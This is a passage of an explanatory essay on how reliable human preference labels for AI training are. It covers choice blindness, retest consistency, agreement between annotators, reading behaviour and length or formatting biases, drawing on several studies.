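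This effect on voting may not be general. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no change in voting intentions in Argentina. They also found people were less confident in altered answers even when they didn't report the alteration, which suggests something about those answers bothered them.

### Swapping an AI answer

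Wu applied the method to the kind of judgement used to train AI systems. Fifty people, recruited through the research platform Prolific, each compared 20 pairs of AI responses after reading the conversation that led to each pair. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons, and each response was 50 to 500 characters long.

After half of the comparisons, participants saw a single response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and had to justify the choice in writing. In four out of ten of these cases, the response shown was the one they had rejected. The page had no A or B label, and participants couldn't look at the pair again.

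Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly wrote that this was not the response they had selected. That happened in 18 of 200 cases, or 9 percent. The other 182 justifications were about as long as those for genuine choices and took about as long to write. Wu sorted all 200 by which response their content matched:

| Justification | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the swap | 18 | "This is not the answer I selected" |
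| Fits the response originally chosen | 69 | Praise for details about Columbus that only the chosen response contained |
| Fits the swapped response | 42 | Praise for a list of steps that only the swapped response contained |
| Too vague to match to either | 71 | "Good response. I like it" |

Wu's main illustration comes from the third group. A user had asked why Lucifer is called the "morning star". The participant chose a response explaining that people had associated the devil with Venus, which shines brightly in the morning sky. The next page instead showed a response stating that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised this response's "specific and accurate information" about Lucifer's brightness.

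This case is striking because the second response is wrong about what Lucifer is and barely answers the question. But both responses mention something very bright in the sky, and someone who skimmed them might have mistaken the second for the first. Two answers to the same question can be much more alike than two faces. Wu required only that the responses in a pair differ by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, based on how many characters must change to turn one into the other. Some pairs may have been close to paraphrases, so missing a swap between them would tell us very little.

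The 69 justifications that fit the original choice matter more in judging whether annotators had a preference. They outnumber the 42 that fit the swapped response, even though the swapped response was on the screen. The obvious explanation is that many participants remembered what they had liked, and Wu accepts that they showed a kind of implicit memory.

However, if people tend to choose the more detailed response, a stock phrase such as "it gives more detail" will usually fit the original choice, even if the writer has forgotten everything about it. Wu could check this using the justifications participants wrote for unswapped choices. If those often seemed to fit the rejected response, which was off the screen, matching justifications to responses would be unreliable.

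Language models did the first round of coding, judging whether participants noticed the swap and which response their justifications matched. The coding of detection seems fairly safe, because the models only had to find an explicit complaint, and the two models used for this agreed every time. Matching a reason to one of two similar responses takes more judgement. A second group of models reviewed the cases that the first had matched to the swapped response and moved 13 of them to other categories. Wu reports checking the first round by hand but says that human validation of a sample would strengthen the results.

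### Were some participants better at catching swaps?

Wu describes the effect as uniform because 39 of the 50 participants missed all four swaps. If each swap independently had a 91 percent chance of going unnoticed, the chance of missing all four would be 0.91⁴, or about 0.69. About 34 participants would then miss all four, so 39 might look like an ordinary fluctuation.

But the other 11 people made all 18 detections. If those detections had fallen at random across the 200 swaps, about 16 people would have made at least one, and the chance of 11 or fewer people making them all would have been less than 1 in 1,000. So the effect varied between people. The same pattern appears with faces in *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, where 27 of 60 people missed all three swaps of neutral faces. About 17 would have done so if detections were independent.

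Wu's 95 percent confidence interval for missed swaps, 86.2 to 94.2 percent, is probably too narrow because it treats 200 swaps seen by 50 people as 200 independent observations. Some participants may have read more carefully than others, and catching one swap may have made people look out for the next. Johansson and colleagues worried about the second possibility, so they recalculated their results without any trials that followed a person's first detection.

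Eleven of the 50 people objected to a swap at the time. The other 39 missed every swap, but nine of them described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. In total, 20 people, or 40 percent, showed some awareness of it. The 9 percent detection rate is a share of swaps, so it is a poor guide to how many people noticed something.

### What a missed swap means for the label

Suppose the annotator in the tenancy example clicks B, the long answer with the fourteen-day deadline. The next page shows the short answer A as their choice, and they write that it is clear and practical. They have missed the swap, but the dataset still records B because the software saved the click before changing the page. B may be a bad label, but the swap did not affect its quality.

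Wu argues that it doesn't matter for AI training whether silent participants noticed the swap, because either way they "produce the same corrupted training signal". This would be true if something reversed annotators' choices after they made them, but ordinarily nothing does. In this experiment, the researcher reversed them. Wu also trained reward models on deliberately flipped labels. That experiment shows how such reversals would affect a model, but it can't show that annotators chose badly in the first place.

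Missed swaps matter for quality control. If a software fault reversed some labels, asking annotators to explain their recorded choices would probably reveal few of the errors. Developers can collect a one-sentence explanation with each choice, as Lv and colleagues did, but a sensible reason doesn't prove that it decided the choice, since the person who praised the wrong "morning star" response also gave a sensible-sounding reason.

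Other features of Wu's design probably raised the number of missed swaps. The original pair had disappeared, so participants had to compare the response on the screen with their memory. Wu acknowledges that professional annotation software often keeps both responses in view. Wu also asked participants only for a justification, so anyone who noticed the swap had to report it in the justification box.

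Wu's counting rule was also strict, because criticising the displayed response was not enough to count as noticing the swap. An annotator who had chosen B, was shown A and wrote "too short, and it doesn't say what the landlord owes" would count as having missed it. But that annotator would be rejecting A for the second time, which is some evidence of a steady preference for B.

### People who notice and say nothing

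Some participants in these experiments notice the swap but don't say so. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tried to identify them in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between pairs of colour photographs on a computer, which swapped eight of their 30 choices. Participants looked at the supposed choice for five seconds while a camera measured their pupils, then explained it. Afterwards, the researchers revealed the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30.

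Participants reported 56 percent of the swaps at the time and afterwards correctly identified 115 of the other 138 (83 percent). They wrongly picked out only about 3 percent of the genuine pairs, so they weren't just guessing. Ten people reported no swaps during the experiment, yet afterwards they identified an average of 6.7 of their eight. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Other participants blamed the computer or thought they had pressed the wrong key.

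Pupils tend to widen when people are surprised, and participants' pupils were wider after swaps than after genuine choices, including swaps they didn't report. This may mean they noticed the swaps, but mental effort can also widen pupils. According to Grassi and colleagues, Johansson and his collaborators attributed a similar result of their own to mental effort. The later identifications are stronger evidence that participants noticed, because they had to say which pictures were wrong.

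The evidence that people notice swaps they don't report is weaker for faces. In a second experiment, 23 people compared black-and-white photographs of women, much like those in the original card trick. Afterwards, they identified only 20 of the 68 swaps they hadn't reported (29 percent). They may have noticed more at the time and forgotten which faces were involved, or they may have missed most of them. Their pupils widened even after swaps they never reported or identified, so they reacted in some way, but it isn't clear that they were aware of it.

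Short AI answers could resemble either the photographs or the faces. A fourteen-day deadline is easy to remember, but two polite paragraphs of similar advice may be as hard to tell apart as two unfamiliar faces. Wu's participants were also paid workers whose past approval ratings had qualified them for the study, so some may have noticed an unexpected response and justified it rather than suggest that they had clicked the wrong one. Nobody asked them afterwards to pick out the swapped pairs, so it is hard to say how many did this.

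Detection rates also depend heavily on what researchers count as detection. Grassi and colleagues counted a clear reference to the original picture as a report of the swap, while Wu put justifications that fit the original response in a separate, undetected group. If all 69 of these justifications counted as detections, Wu's rate would rise from 9 to 43.5 percent. That is an upper limit, because some of them may not have referred to the original clearly enough to meet Grassi and colleagues' standard.

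### Helping people remember

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the card trick with 30 students, using three swaps each, to test whether people could catch more swaps with help. After one of the three swaps, the student left the supposed choice face down while an interviewer helped them relive the decision, asking what they had looked at first, what happened next and how they knew they had decided. The interviewer avoided "why" questions and suggested nothing about the faces. Most of these interviews took over half an hour, and the student turned the picture over only afterwards.

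Students detected 20 of 25 swaps (80 percent) after an interview and 16 of 48 (33 percent) without one. Most noticed later rather than immediately. They objected as soon as they saw the picture in only 8 of the 25 cases with an interview and 5 of the 48 without one. The interviewer knew which pictures were false. The researchers argue that this couldn't have biased the results much because the interviewer never described the faces, but a second interviewer who didn't know which were false would have removed this doubt.

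Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people can access their decision processes if someone guides them. Their result more directly shows that people can remember which face they chose. Half an hour spent picturing a face would make a false one easier to spot, even if the student's account of how they decided was invented. This narrower finding is still useful for annotation. If an interviewer can later draw out information about the original choice, then an annotator's failure to object a second after clicking is weak evidence that they had nothing in mind.

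*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, by Morris, Carlson and colleagues, describes a better way to test people's stated reasons. The researchers have people make a series of choices between options with several attributes, infer from the choices how each person decided, and compare this with the person's own account. The same could be done with annotators. An annotator who claims to value accuracy but reliably picks the longer answer, whether or not it is right, would be mistaken about their reasons even if they noticed every swap.

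### Missing a swap and still having a preference

Someone who accepts the opposite of their choice may never have had a preference. Hall and colleagues considered this explanation for their moral survey and resisted it, partly because it would imply that half of Swedes have no real views on the most prominent moral issues of the day. That conclusion is uncomfortable but possible, and Converse reached a similar one about Americans in 1964.

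*Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) gives more direct evidence that a person can have a repeatable preference and still miss a swap. Forty people chose between 15 pairs of faces, and the experimenter swapped their choice in three of them. They then went through all the pairs again with no swaps. When the experimenter had returned the face they chose, they picked it again 93 percent of the time. People with no preference would do so only about half the time, unless they were trying to be consistent with their first answer. Yet the same people, choosing between the same kinds of faces, failed to report two-thirds of the swaps.

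The swaps also changed what people chose next. Participants returned to their original choice 57 percent of the time after a swap, compared with 93 percent when there was no swap. This is the most reliable of the comparisons because the researchers decided at random which choices to swap. Participants who detected a swap returned to their original choice 83 percent of the time. After an undetected swap the figure was 44 percent, so they were slightly more likely to pick the face they had first rejected. However, people may have missed swaps mainly where their preference was weak to begin with, which would lower the 44 percent figure even if the swap had no effect.

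Looking longer at the rejected face doesn't seem to explain the change. In a second experiment, the researchers openly gave some participants the face they had rejected and let them look at it for ten seconds. They still repeated their original choice 78 percent of the time, compared with about 62 percent for participants who received the rejected face through a secret swap. Johansson and colleagues think people infer their preferences partly from what they believe they have chosen, much as they might infer someone else's.

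Grassi and colleagues offer a less surprising explanation, that some participants notice the new option, find it acceptable and change their minds. They also point to contrary results, including those of Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*. Under either explanation, the person could have had a real preference for one face when they pointed to it and for the other a few minutes later.

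Wu cites this work to argue that choice blindness changes preferences as well as hiding them, but Wu's participants never saw the same pair twice. A follow-up could show each pair again after the justification page and ask annotators to choose again, with both responses visible and a button for reporting mistakes. If annotators who had missed a swap still chose their original response as often as other annotators did, they probably had a preference that the swap didn't change. If they moved towards the response they had been given in its place, the next step would be to find out whether they had been unsure from the start or had persuaded themselves while explaining why they liked it.

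## How often do people repeat a choice, and how often do they agree with others?

In the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* study, ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 cases, or 68 percent. In a study by Lv and colleagues, two experts judging the same pair of research reports agreed about 71 percent of the time. The tasks were too different to conclude from these figures that people agree with others slightly more than with themselves. Working out what either figure implies about whether people had a preference also takes some arithmetic.

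### Four ways to check a choice

Suppose the annotator in the tenancy example chooses the longer answer, B, and a researcher shows them the same pair a week later. If they choose A this time, their first choice probably wasn't a firm preference, unless they have learnt some tenancy law since. If they choose B again, they may have a steady preference or may just remember their first choice.

The researcher could also swap the positions of the two texts on the screen. Someone who always clicks the right-hand text would repeat every choice and get a perfect score on a retest that kept the positions fixed, but would reverse every choice if the texts were swapped.

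Another way to check an annotator's consistency is to add a third answer, C. If the annotator picks A over B, B over C and C over A, the choices form a cycle, and no ranking of the three answers fits them. A researcher can run this check in one sitting. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) contrasts it with the usual retest, which takes time and money. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the alpha coefficient, warned that answers can also change on a retest because annotators are careless or distracted, or because their standards slip as they tire.

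Finally, the researcher can give the pair to other people. Many projects already collect several votes per pair, so this check often requires no extra votes. But with only one vote from each person, the researcher can't tell whether people disagree because their tastes differ or because their own choices are inconsistent.

All four checks concern reliability rather than validity, so people who always pick the longer answer would pass them all.

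### The three-day retest

Participants in the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* retest compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. A model answered each question twice, once with stored facts about the participant and once without. The participants knew what they had wanted when they asked, which the annotator in the tenancy example can only guess, but they still failed to repeat almost a third of their choices. People can therefore be inconsistent even when they judge answers to their own questions. However, some of the questions may have been old, and people may not care much which answer they choose if they settled the matter weeks ago.

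Near-identical answers are unlikely to be the main cause, because the researchers had screened the pairs for substantial differences. The strength of the first preference may matter more. People who had called an answer "much better" preferred it again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9 percent), compared with 17 of 29 (58.6 percent) for "slightly better". The researchers then used only the strong preferences to train and test their reward model, which was a reasonable choice. But the sample is small, and a gap this large would appear about one time in six even if strength made no difference.

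The overall figure is uncertain too. If the 75 choices were independent, the 95 percent interval would be roughly 57 to 78 percent, but the true uncertainty is greater because only ten people made the choices.

Some of the 24 changed judgements may have been ties rather than reversals. Participants had preferred one side in all 75 pairs the first time, but the second time they could also say that the two answers were about the same, which the researchers counted as a failure to repeat. Ties made up 18 percent of judgements in the study as a whole. If they were equally common in the retest, they would account for 13 or 14 of the 24 changes, and people would have repeated their choice in about 83 percent of the remaining pairs.

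Other tasks have produced higher repeat rates. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research papers, two annotators each labelled a set of examples that included 80 hidden repeats. They gave the same label both times for 61 and 67 of the repeats (76 and 84 percent). The first annotator switched to the label "annoying" three times and away from it four times, as random wavering would produce. The second used that label for 5.6 percent of recent examples in one batch and 10.0 percent in another, labelled on a different day. This looks more like a shifting standard, which a repeat rate can't distinguish from wavering.

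Repeat rates also depend on which items people see. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), people assessed 50 research papers section by section in two rounds. The rounds correlated at 0.82 on Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two rankings order pairs of items. Without ties, about 91 percent of pairs would be in the same order both times. But a long ranking contains many pairs that are far apart, which are easy to order the same way twice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more consistent, at 0.91, though the paper notes that a model can also be consistent by repeating the same bias.

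One part of a judgement can be more stable than another. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had an expert reader divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's role in the story. Months later, the reader divided the myths in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. An annotator might likewise notice the fourteen-day deadline on every reading but treat it as a useful detail one week and a warning sign the next.

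### What a 68 percent repeat rate could mean

Suppose a person leans towards one answer in every pair, and picks it with probability p each time they see the pair. Ignoring ties, the probability that they make the same choice twice is:

p² + (1 - p)²

The first term is the chance of picking the favoured answer twice, and the second is the chance of picking the other one twice. A repeat rate of 68 percent implies p is 0.8, because 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. In this account, people have a real preference on every pair but choose against it one time in five.

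Converse's "black-and-white" model would produce the same rate if people had a fixed choice on 36 percent of pairs and chose at random on the other 64 percent (0.36 + 0.64/2 = 0.68). Under this model, nearly two thirds of the labels carry no information, whereas under the first account every label carries some.

Showing each pair a third time can't settle the matter. When there are only two options, the share of pairs that get the same choice three times follows directly from the share that get it twice. The two accounts begin to differ at the fourth showing:

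| Result | Leaning on every pair, p = 0.8 | Fixed on 36% of pairs, coin toss on 64% |
|---|---|---|
| Same choice in two showings | 68% | 68% |
| Same choice in three showings | 52% | 52% |
| Same choice in four showings | 41% | 44% |
| Three to one in four showings | 44% | 32% |
| Two to two in four showings | 15% | 24% |

A researcher who counted only unanimous results would need about 2,300 pairs, each shown four times, to have an 80 percent chance of telling the accounts apart. Counting two-two splits instead would reduce the number to about 150 pairs, because the accounts differ more in how often those splits should occur. The showings would also have to be far enough apart for people to forget their earlier choices.

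The rate at which people repeat their choices can understate how accurately a model could predict them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes its reward model's 72.8 percent accuracy as approaching the 73.9 percent repeat rate for strong preferences. If people have fixed choices on some pairs and choose at random on the rest, 73.9 percent is the best any model could do. But if they lean equally strongly on every pair, the same repeat rate implies that they choose the text they favor about 85 percent of the time, and a model that knew every leaning would predict 85 percent of choices. So if the two showings of each pair are independent, the repeat rate is the lowest that the maximum accuracy could be.

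### Swapped sides and cycles

Researchers often test AI judges for order effects. In *What Proves You Wrong*, for example, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge compare 1,200 pairs of research proposals in both orders. For 250 pairs, it changed its verdict or called a tie at least once. There is less evidence on order effects in people.

Annotators in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) favoured the second response by a margin of 5.1 percent. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, so position may not explain the margin. The paper treats it as small compared with order effects in some AI judges, which reach 25 to 75 percent. But a small margin can also result from strong habits that mostly cancel out. If 30 percent of clicks went to the first response out of habit and 35 percent went to the second, those habits would produce a margin of only 5 points, even though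 almost two thirds of clicks had nothing to do with the text.

Showing a judge the same pair in both orders would reveal these habits. Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, counted a judge as order-biased on a pair if it picked the first answer in both orders or the last answer in both. A judge picking at random would choose the first answer both times on a quarter of pairs, so only a rate clearly above 25 percent suggests a habit.

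In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) had annotators compare chatbot answers in ten Indian languages, on questions about health, finance and local culture. The researchers repeated 10 percent of the pairs with the sides reversed, and more than 90 percent of the verdicts were consistent. However, the study used a majority vote of three people for each pair, and majority votes are more consistent than individual votes. If the 90 percent figure describes majority votes, individuals may have repeated their own choice only about 76 percent of the time, assuming no ties and equally strong leanings.

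Choosing between two texts may also be relatively easy. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) found that an answer's position had more influence on people's choices when more answers were visible at once.

Measured rates of cycles are harder to find, partly because many datasets, including the reports that Lv and colleagues collected, contain only two texts per question. Watts and colleagues compared every pair of models on each question, which would let someone count cycles if the same person had judged all three pairs in a group of three models. They used the results to rank the models.

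Someone who chose by coin toss would, on average, produce a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three texts. Five texts contain ten such groups, so that person would average 2.5 cycles. The maximum is five, according to a formula by the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith, which *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) extends to comparisons with ties. Ties allow other inconsistencies, such as calling A equal to B and B equal to C but preferring A to C. That can be reasonable, though, if the two differences are each too small to notice but add up to a noticeable one.

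A person with a coherent ranking will still produce some cycles if they sometimes choose against it. Suppose they pick A over B 80 percent of the time, and B over C 80 percent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, they will pick A over C 94 percent of the time, and their three choices will form a cycle in about 7.5 percent of cases. An occasional cycle is weak evidence that someone lacks a ranking, but a rate near 25 percent would suggest that they do.

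### How often do annotators agree?

Lv and colleagues measured agreement on 5,651 pairs of research reports, each judged by three of their 16 experts. Raw agreement was 71.4 percent and kappa was 0.43. All three experts chose the same report for 57.8 percent of pairs. Agreement was higher on subjects where readers can check more of the claims. Kappa was 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.48 for science and technology, compared with 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts.

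The researchers kept only the two best reports on each question, which probably lowered these figures. Training probably raised them, because experts had to match the researchers' own labels on at least 80 percent of 20 practice pairs before starting. Some of these pairs reappeared in later batches, and the researchers retrained anyone whose accuracy on them fell below 80 percent. The agreement rate therefore partly reflects how well the experts learnt the researchers' standards.

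Lv and colleagues call 71.4 percent a practical upper bound for models trained on their labels. Their own system is 65.7 percent accurate, and they conclude that most of its remaining error comes from ambiguous pairs. But the labels are majority votes, which can be easier to predict than one expert's choice. If each expert independently picked the more popular report with probability 0.83, two experts would agree about 71 percent of the time, but a model that always picked the more popular report would match the majority of three experts 92 percent of the time. The researchers' conclusion would hold if the experts were unanimous on some pairs and chose at random on the rest, but the data don't establish that they did.

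In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people agreed only 56 percent of the time about which of two arguments was more persuasive, little better than chance, but a language model matched their majority vote 72 percent of the time.

When ties are allowed, annotators often disagree about whether to call one. Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, asked six colleagues to compare 120 pairs of AI answers, with ties allowed. They dropped one person who agreed less with the others, and the remaining five had an alpha of 0.47. In 63 percent of disagreements between two annotators, one called a tie and the other chose an answer. When both chose an answer, kappa averaged 0.68, equivalent to 84 percent raw agreement if the choices are evenly split.

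Zheng and colleagues found a similar gap in 2023. People in their study agreed about 63 percent of the time with ties included and 81 percent without, according to *MindTailor* (2026). Much of the apparent disagreement about which text is better may be about whether the difference is large enough to matter. However, excluding ties also removes many of the hardest pairs. Lv and colleagues made their experts choose even on hard pairs, which may be one reason their agreement rate is lower than 81 percent. Casu and colleagues didn't ask annotators why they called a tie, so a tie could mean that the answers were equally good or that the annotator couldn't tell.

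An older study by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) also found agreement of about 63 percent, in this case between the company's researchers and its crowd workers. These are two different groups, and the answers they judged came from much weaker models than today's.

People who often disagree on individual pairs may still be able to judge the texts to some extent. Wang and colleagues asked three computer science students which of two research proposals was the better next experiment, and their agreement was low (alpha = 0.24). But when the researchers mixed in crude proposals generated from a template, the students preferred the real proposal in 11 of 12 judgements. Their pooled choices also ranked the four AI models that wrote the real proposals in the same order as the AI judge did.

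### Different tastes or changing minds?

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that most disagreements between annotators reflect individual tastes rather than mistakes. They studied two datasets. In MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs of responses, four people compared each pair directly. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences from the differences. A pair counted as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them felt strongly. This was true of 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. Annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions in 11 percent of all pairs in MultiPref and 15 percent in HelpSteer2.

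The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs to look for causes, allowing more than one per pair. Length was a factor in 38 percent of the MultiPref sample and 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 sample. An ambiguous request was a factor in 20 and 22 percent, and errors in the responses were a factor in 14 and 24 percent. In one pair, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the responses were 356 and 53 words long. The tenancy answers also differ in length, but the longer one may also be wrong.

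If these disagreements are differences in taste, a reward model that treats them as noise will be too confident. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on combined HelpSteer2 scores. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed and 1.22 points when they diverged.

Their examples make the explanation plausible, but they can't show that the tastes are lasting, because each annotator judged a pair only once. If four annotators had the same leaning on every pair and followed it 80 percent of the time, as the three-day retest might suggest, they would still split on 59 percent of pairs, well above the 39 percent in MultiPref. Ties make this comparison rough, but inconsistency within individuals could clearly produce a lot of disagreement. For example, someone might want a long answer on Monday and a short one on Tuesday. Length would then be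 a real cause of disagreement, even if the annotators had no lasting differences in taste.

To separate the two, a researcher needs repeated judgements from several people on the same pairs. Let p now be an annotator's own probability of picking A, which can differ from person to person. If all the judgements are independent, then for any pair:

average repeat rate - average agreement between people = 2 × variance of p

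The variance measures how much p differs between annotators. Suppose half of them pick A 90 percent of the time and the other half pick it 30 percent of the time. On average, they repeat their own choice 70 percent of the time, but two people chosen at random agree only 52 percent of the time. The 18-point gap comes entirely from lasting differences between annotators. If everyone had the same p, there would be no gap, however inconsistent their choices were. If half always picked A and half always picked B, everyone would repeat every choice, but two people chosen at random would agree only 50 percent of the time, the same as chance.

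People can agree with others more than with themselves when something changes everyone's mind at once, although this formula rules that out on average. Suppose a project's guidelines emphasise warmth when annotators first see the tenancy answers, and they all choose B. A month later, after a reminder to check facts, they all choose A. They agree perfectly on both occasions, but nobody repeats their choice. A project that collected several votes, all in the first month, would record B as a unanimous and apparently reliable winner. Repeating a small share of pairs a month later, with the sides swapped for half of them, would reveal the change and show whether position contributed to it.

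## How much of each text do annotators read?

Annotators who disagree with each other, or with their own earlier choices, may not have read both texts properly. If the fourteen-day deadline appears in the last paragraph of answer B and an annotator stopped reading after the second paragraph, their choice doesn't show whether they would have minded the deadline.

Survey researchers call this kind of shortcut satisficing. Krosnick (1991), in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures*, proposed that when answering a survey question well takes a lot of mental effort, some people settle for an answer that seems satisfactory. They may think about the question incompletely or not at all. They often pick the first reasonable option, agree with any statement they are given, or give every item in a list the same rating. According to the theory, people do this more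 when the question is hard and they have little motivation to think about it. Comparing two long texts is hard, and a paid annotator has no use for the better one. Annotators paid a fixed amount per pair also earn less per hour if they read carefully.

### Following the mouse

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded what annotators read before choosing. They recruited 300 people on Prolific and gave each of them ten pairs of AI responses, so that three people judged each of 1,000 pairs. The pairs came from the same public dataset that Wu used. Responses averaged about 136 words, and the conversation leading up to them averaged 84. The software blurred all the text, and annotators had to move the mouse over words to reveal them. A word counted as read if the mouse stayed on it for at least 160 milliseconds. The resulting dataset is called PreferRead.

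Annotators earned $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs. At the recorded speeds of about a third of a second per word, the ten pairs would have taken around 19 minutes. Someone who read half as much would have earned the same money in about half the time.

On average, annotators covered 55 percent of the words in the responses and 59 percent of those in the prompt. They rarely skipped the beginning of a response but skipped more as it went on, especially in the response they rejected. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in rejected responses and 15.6 in chosen ones. These counts don't fit the coverage figure, because 55 percent coverage of a 136-word response would leave about 61 words unread. The researchers must have counted skipped words differently, so the difference between rejected and chosen responses is more informative than either count.

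de Langis and colleagues suggest that annotators often recognise the weaker response early and stop reading it. The reverse is also possible. Someone who gets bored halfway through a response may reject it because they never reached the useful part.

Annotators went back to text they had already read in 54 percent of trials. They returned to the response they chose in 38 percent, to the rejected response in 25 percent and to the prompt in 26 percent. The researchers think annotators were confirming their choice before submitting it. This would be a weak check if they didn't also look again at the rejected response.

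Some annotators may have ignored the prompt or one of the two responses. Reading all three once takes two moves between them, and each return adds at least one more. Given the re-reading rates, the average would be at least 2.9 moves if everyone had read all three, but the reported average is 2.47. Unless the researchers counted moves differently, annotators must quite often have spent less than a second on one of the three.

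The interface probably changed how people read. Revealing text with a mouse is slower than looking at it, which makes skipping more tempting. Readers also can't glance over the whole page first, which might help them decide where to slow down. But some people in the pilot study said that seeing only a small window of text helped them focus.

### What eye tracking adds

Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, used an eye tracker instead. In a laboratory, twenty-four people with at least a master's degree read pairs of AI responses averaging only 58 words, one response at a time. They could skip prompts on subjects they knew too little about. Even so, their eyes did not settle on about half of the words.

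Readers don't need to look directly at every "a" and "the", so the 55 percent coverage in PreferRead doesn't prove that annotators were careless. They skipped more of the text towards the end of each response, which is stronger evidence of carelessness.

The eye-tracking study also found that readers spent slightly longer per word on rejected responses than on chosen ones, by about 0.2 standard deviations. This doesn't necessarily contradict PreferRead, where people read less of the response they rejected. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues took the labels "chosen" and "rejected" from the original dataset, and their own readers agreed with those labels only 58 percent of the time, so the "rejected" response was often the one the reader preferred. A model that predicts reading times from the text alone also predicted longer times for rejected responses, though the difference was less consistent.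 Some of the extra time may come from the wording of those responses rather than from the act of rejecting them.

### Reading and agreement

Annotators in PreferRead didn't agree much. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.25, which is equivalent to about 62 percent raw agreement if choices are evenly split. In that case, all three annotators would have picked the same response in about 44 percent of pairs, compared with 25 percent if they had chosen at random.

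de Langis and colleagues compared how people read when they agreed and when they disagreed. The last column below converts their test statistics into effect sizes, assuming about 3,000 comparisons between annotators:

| Measure | When annotators agreed | When they disagreed | Approximate effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-reading | More common | Less common | Correlation of 0.06 |
| Looping between the two responses | Less common | More common | Correlation of 0.06 |
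| Moves between sections | 2.42 | 2.56 | 0.12 standard deviations |
| Time per word | 315 ms | 338 ms | 0.10 standard deviations |
| Share of words covered | 58% | 57% | 0.02 standard deviations, not significant |

These differences are small. A correlation of 0.06 would mean that people agreed about 65 percent of the time when they re-read and 59 percent when they didn't. For looping, the figures would be about 57 percent with a loop and 64 percent without. The evidence is also weaker than the reported significance levels suggest, because each judgement counts in two of the comparisons and each person made ten judgements.

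Re-reading is associated with agreement, but looping, a form of re-reading, is associated with disagreement. This is probably because a reader who has found a clear winner goes back once to check it, while a reader facing a close call goes back and forth. If so, the difficulty of the pair affects both the reading and the agreement, and telling annotators to re-read wouldn't necessarily make them agree more.

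### Length, formatting and position

Annotators can see a text's length and layout without reading it to the end. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers compare legal documents that an AI model had written to three standards: excellent, good and intermediate. The better document was also the longer one in 99.3 percent of pairs, which made it hard to tell whether the lawyers were rewarding quality or length. So 12 of the lawyers judged pairs they had seen before, with the excellent document unchanged and the weaker one regenerated to make it longer. Across 300 comparisons, the share of choices for the excellent document fell from 70.3 to 43.7 percent.

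The researchers separate length from other differences by assuming that being longer helps the excellent document as much as being shorter hurts it:

share before = 50 + Q + L

share after = 50 + Q - L

Here L is the effect of length and Q is the effect of everything else, both in percentage points. The results give an L of 13.3 and a Q of 7.0, so about 57 percent would choose the excellent document if both were equally long. Length accounts for roughly two thirds of the excellent document's original advantage over chance. However, the lawyers may have been responding to useful analysis that the longer document may contain. The estimates are also imprecise because there were only 12 lawyers, and the 95 percent interval for Q runs from 0.7 to 13.2.

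The time the lawyers took suggests that they didn't read everything. Each lawyer compared three documents in all three possible pairs, taking a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison. Judging from the reported differences in length, the three documents together typically contained about 4,500 words. Reading them all in under six minutes would require almost 800 words a minute, about three times a normal reading speed. Yang and colleagues accept that the lawyers may have relied partly on shortcuts such as favouring the longer document.

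Visitors to public ranking sites also tend to favour longer and more heavily formatted answers. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, a French government site where people compare two answers to their own prompts. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11 percent higher odds of winning, after adjusting for length, other features of the text and which models wrote the answers. For length, the figure was 8 percent. These effects are modest. In an otherwise even contest, 11 percent higher odds would raise the bolder answer's chance of winning from 50 to 52.6 percent.

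Bold text seemed to matter less to people who voted after longer conversations. It was associated with 16 percent higher odds of winning when people voted after one exchange, but only 3 percent higher odds after two or more. Perhaps people rely less on appearance once they have read more, but they chose whether to continue, so the two groups may differ in other ways. As Zilinskas and colleagues point out, better answers may also use more bold text because they are better organised. Separating these explanations would require an experiment that changes only the formatting.

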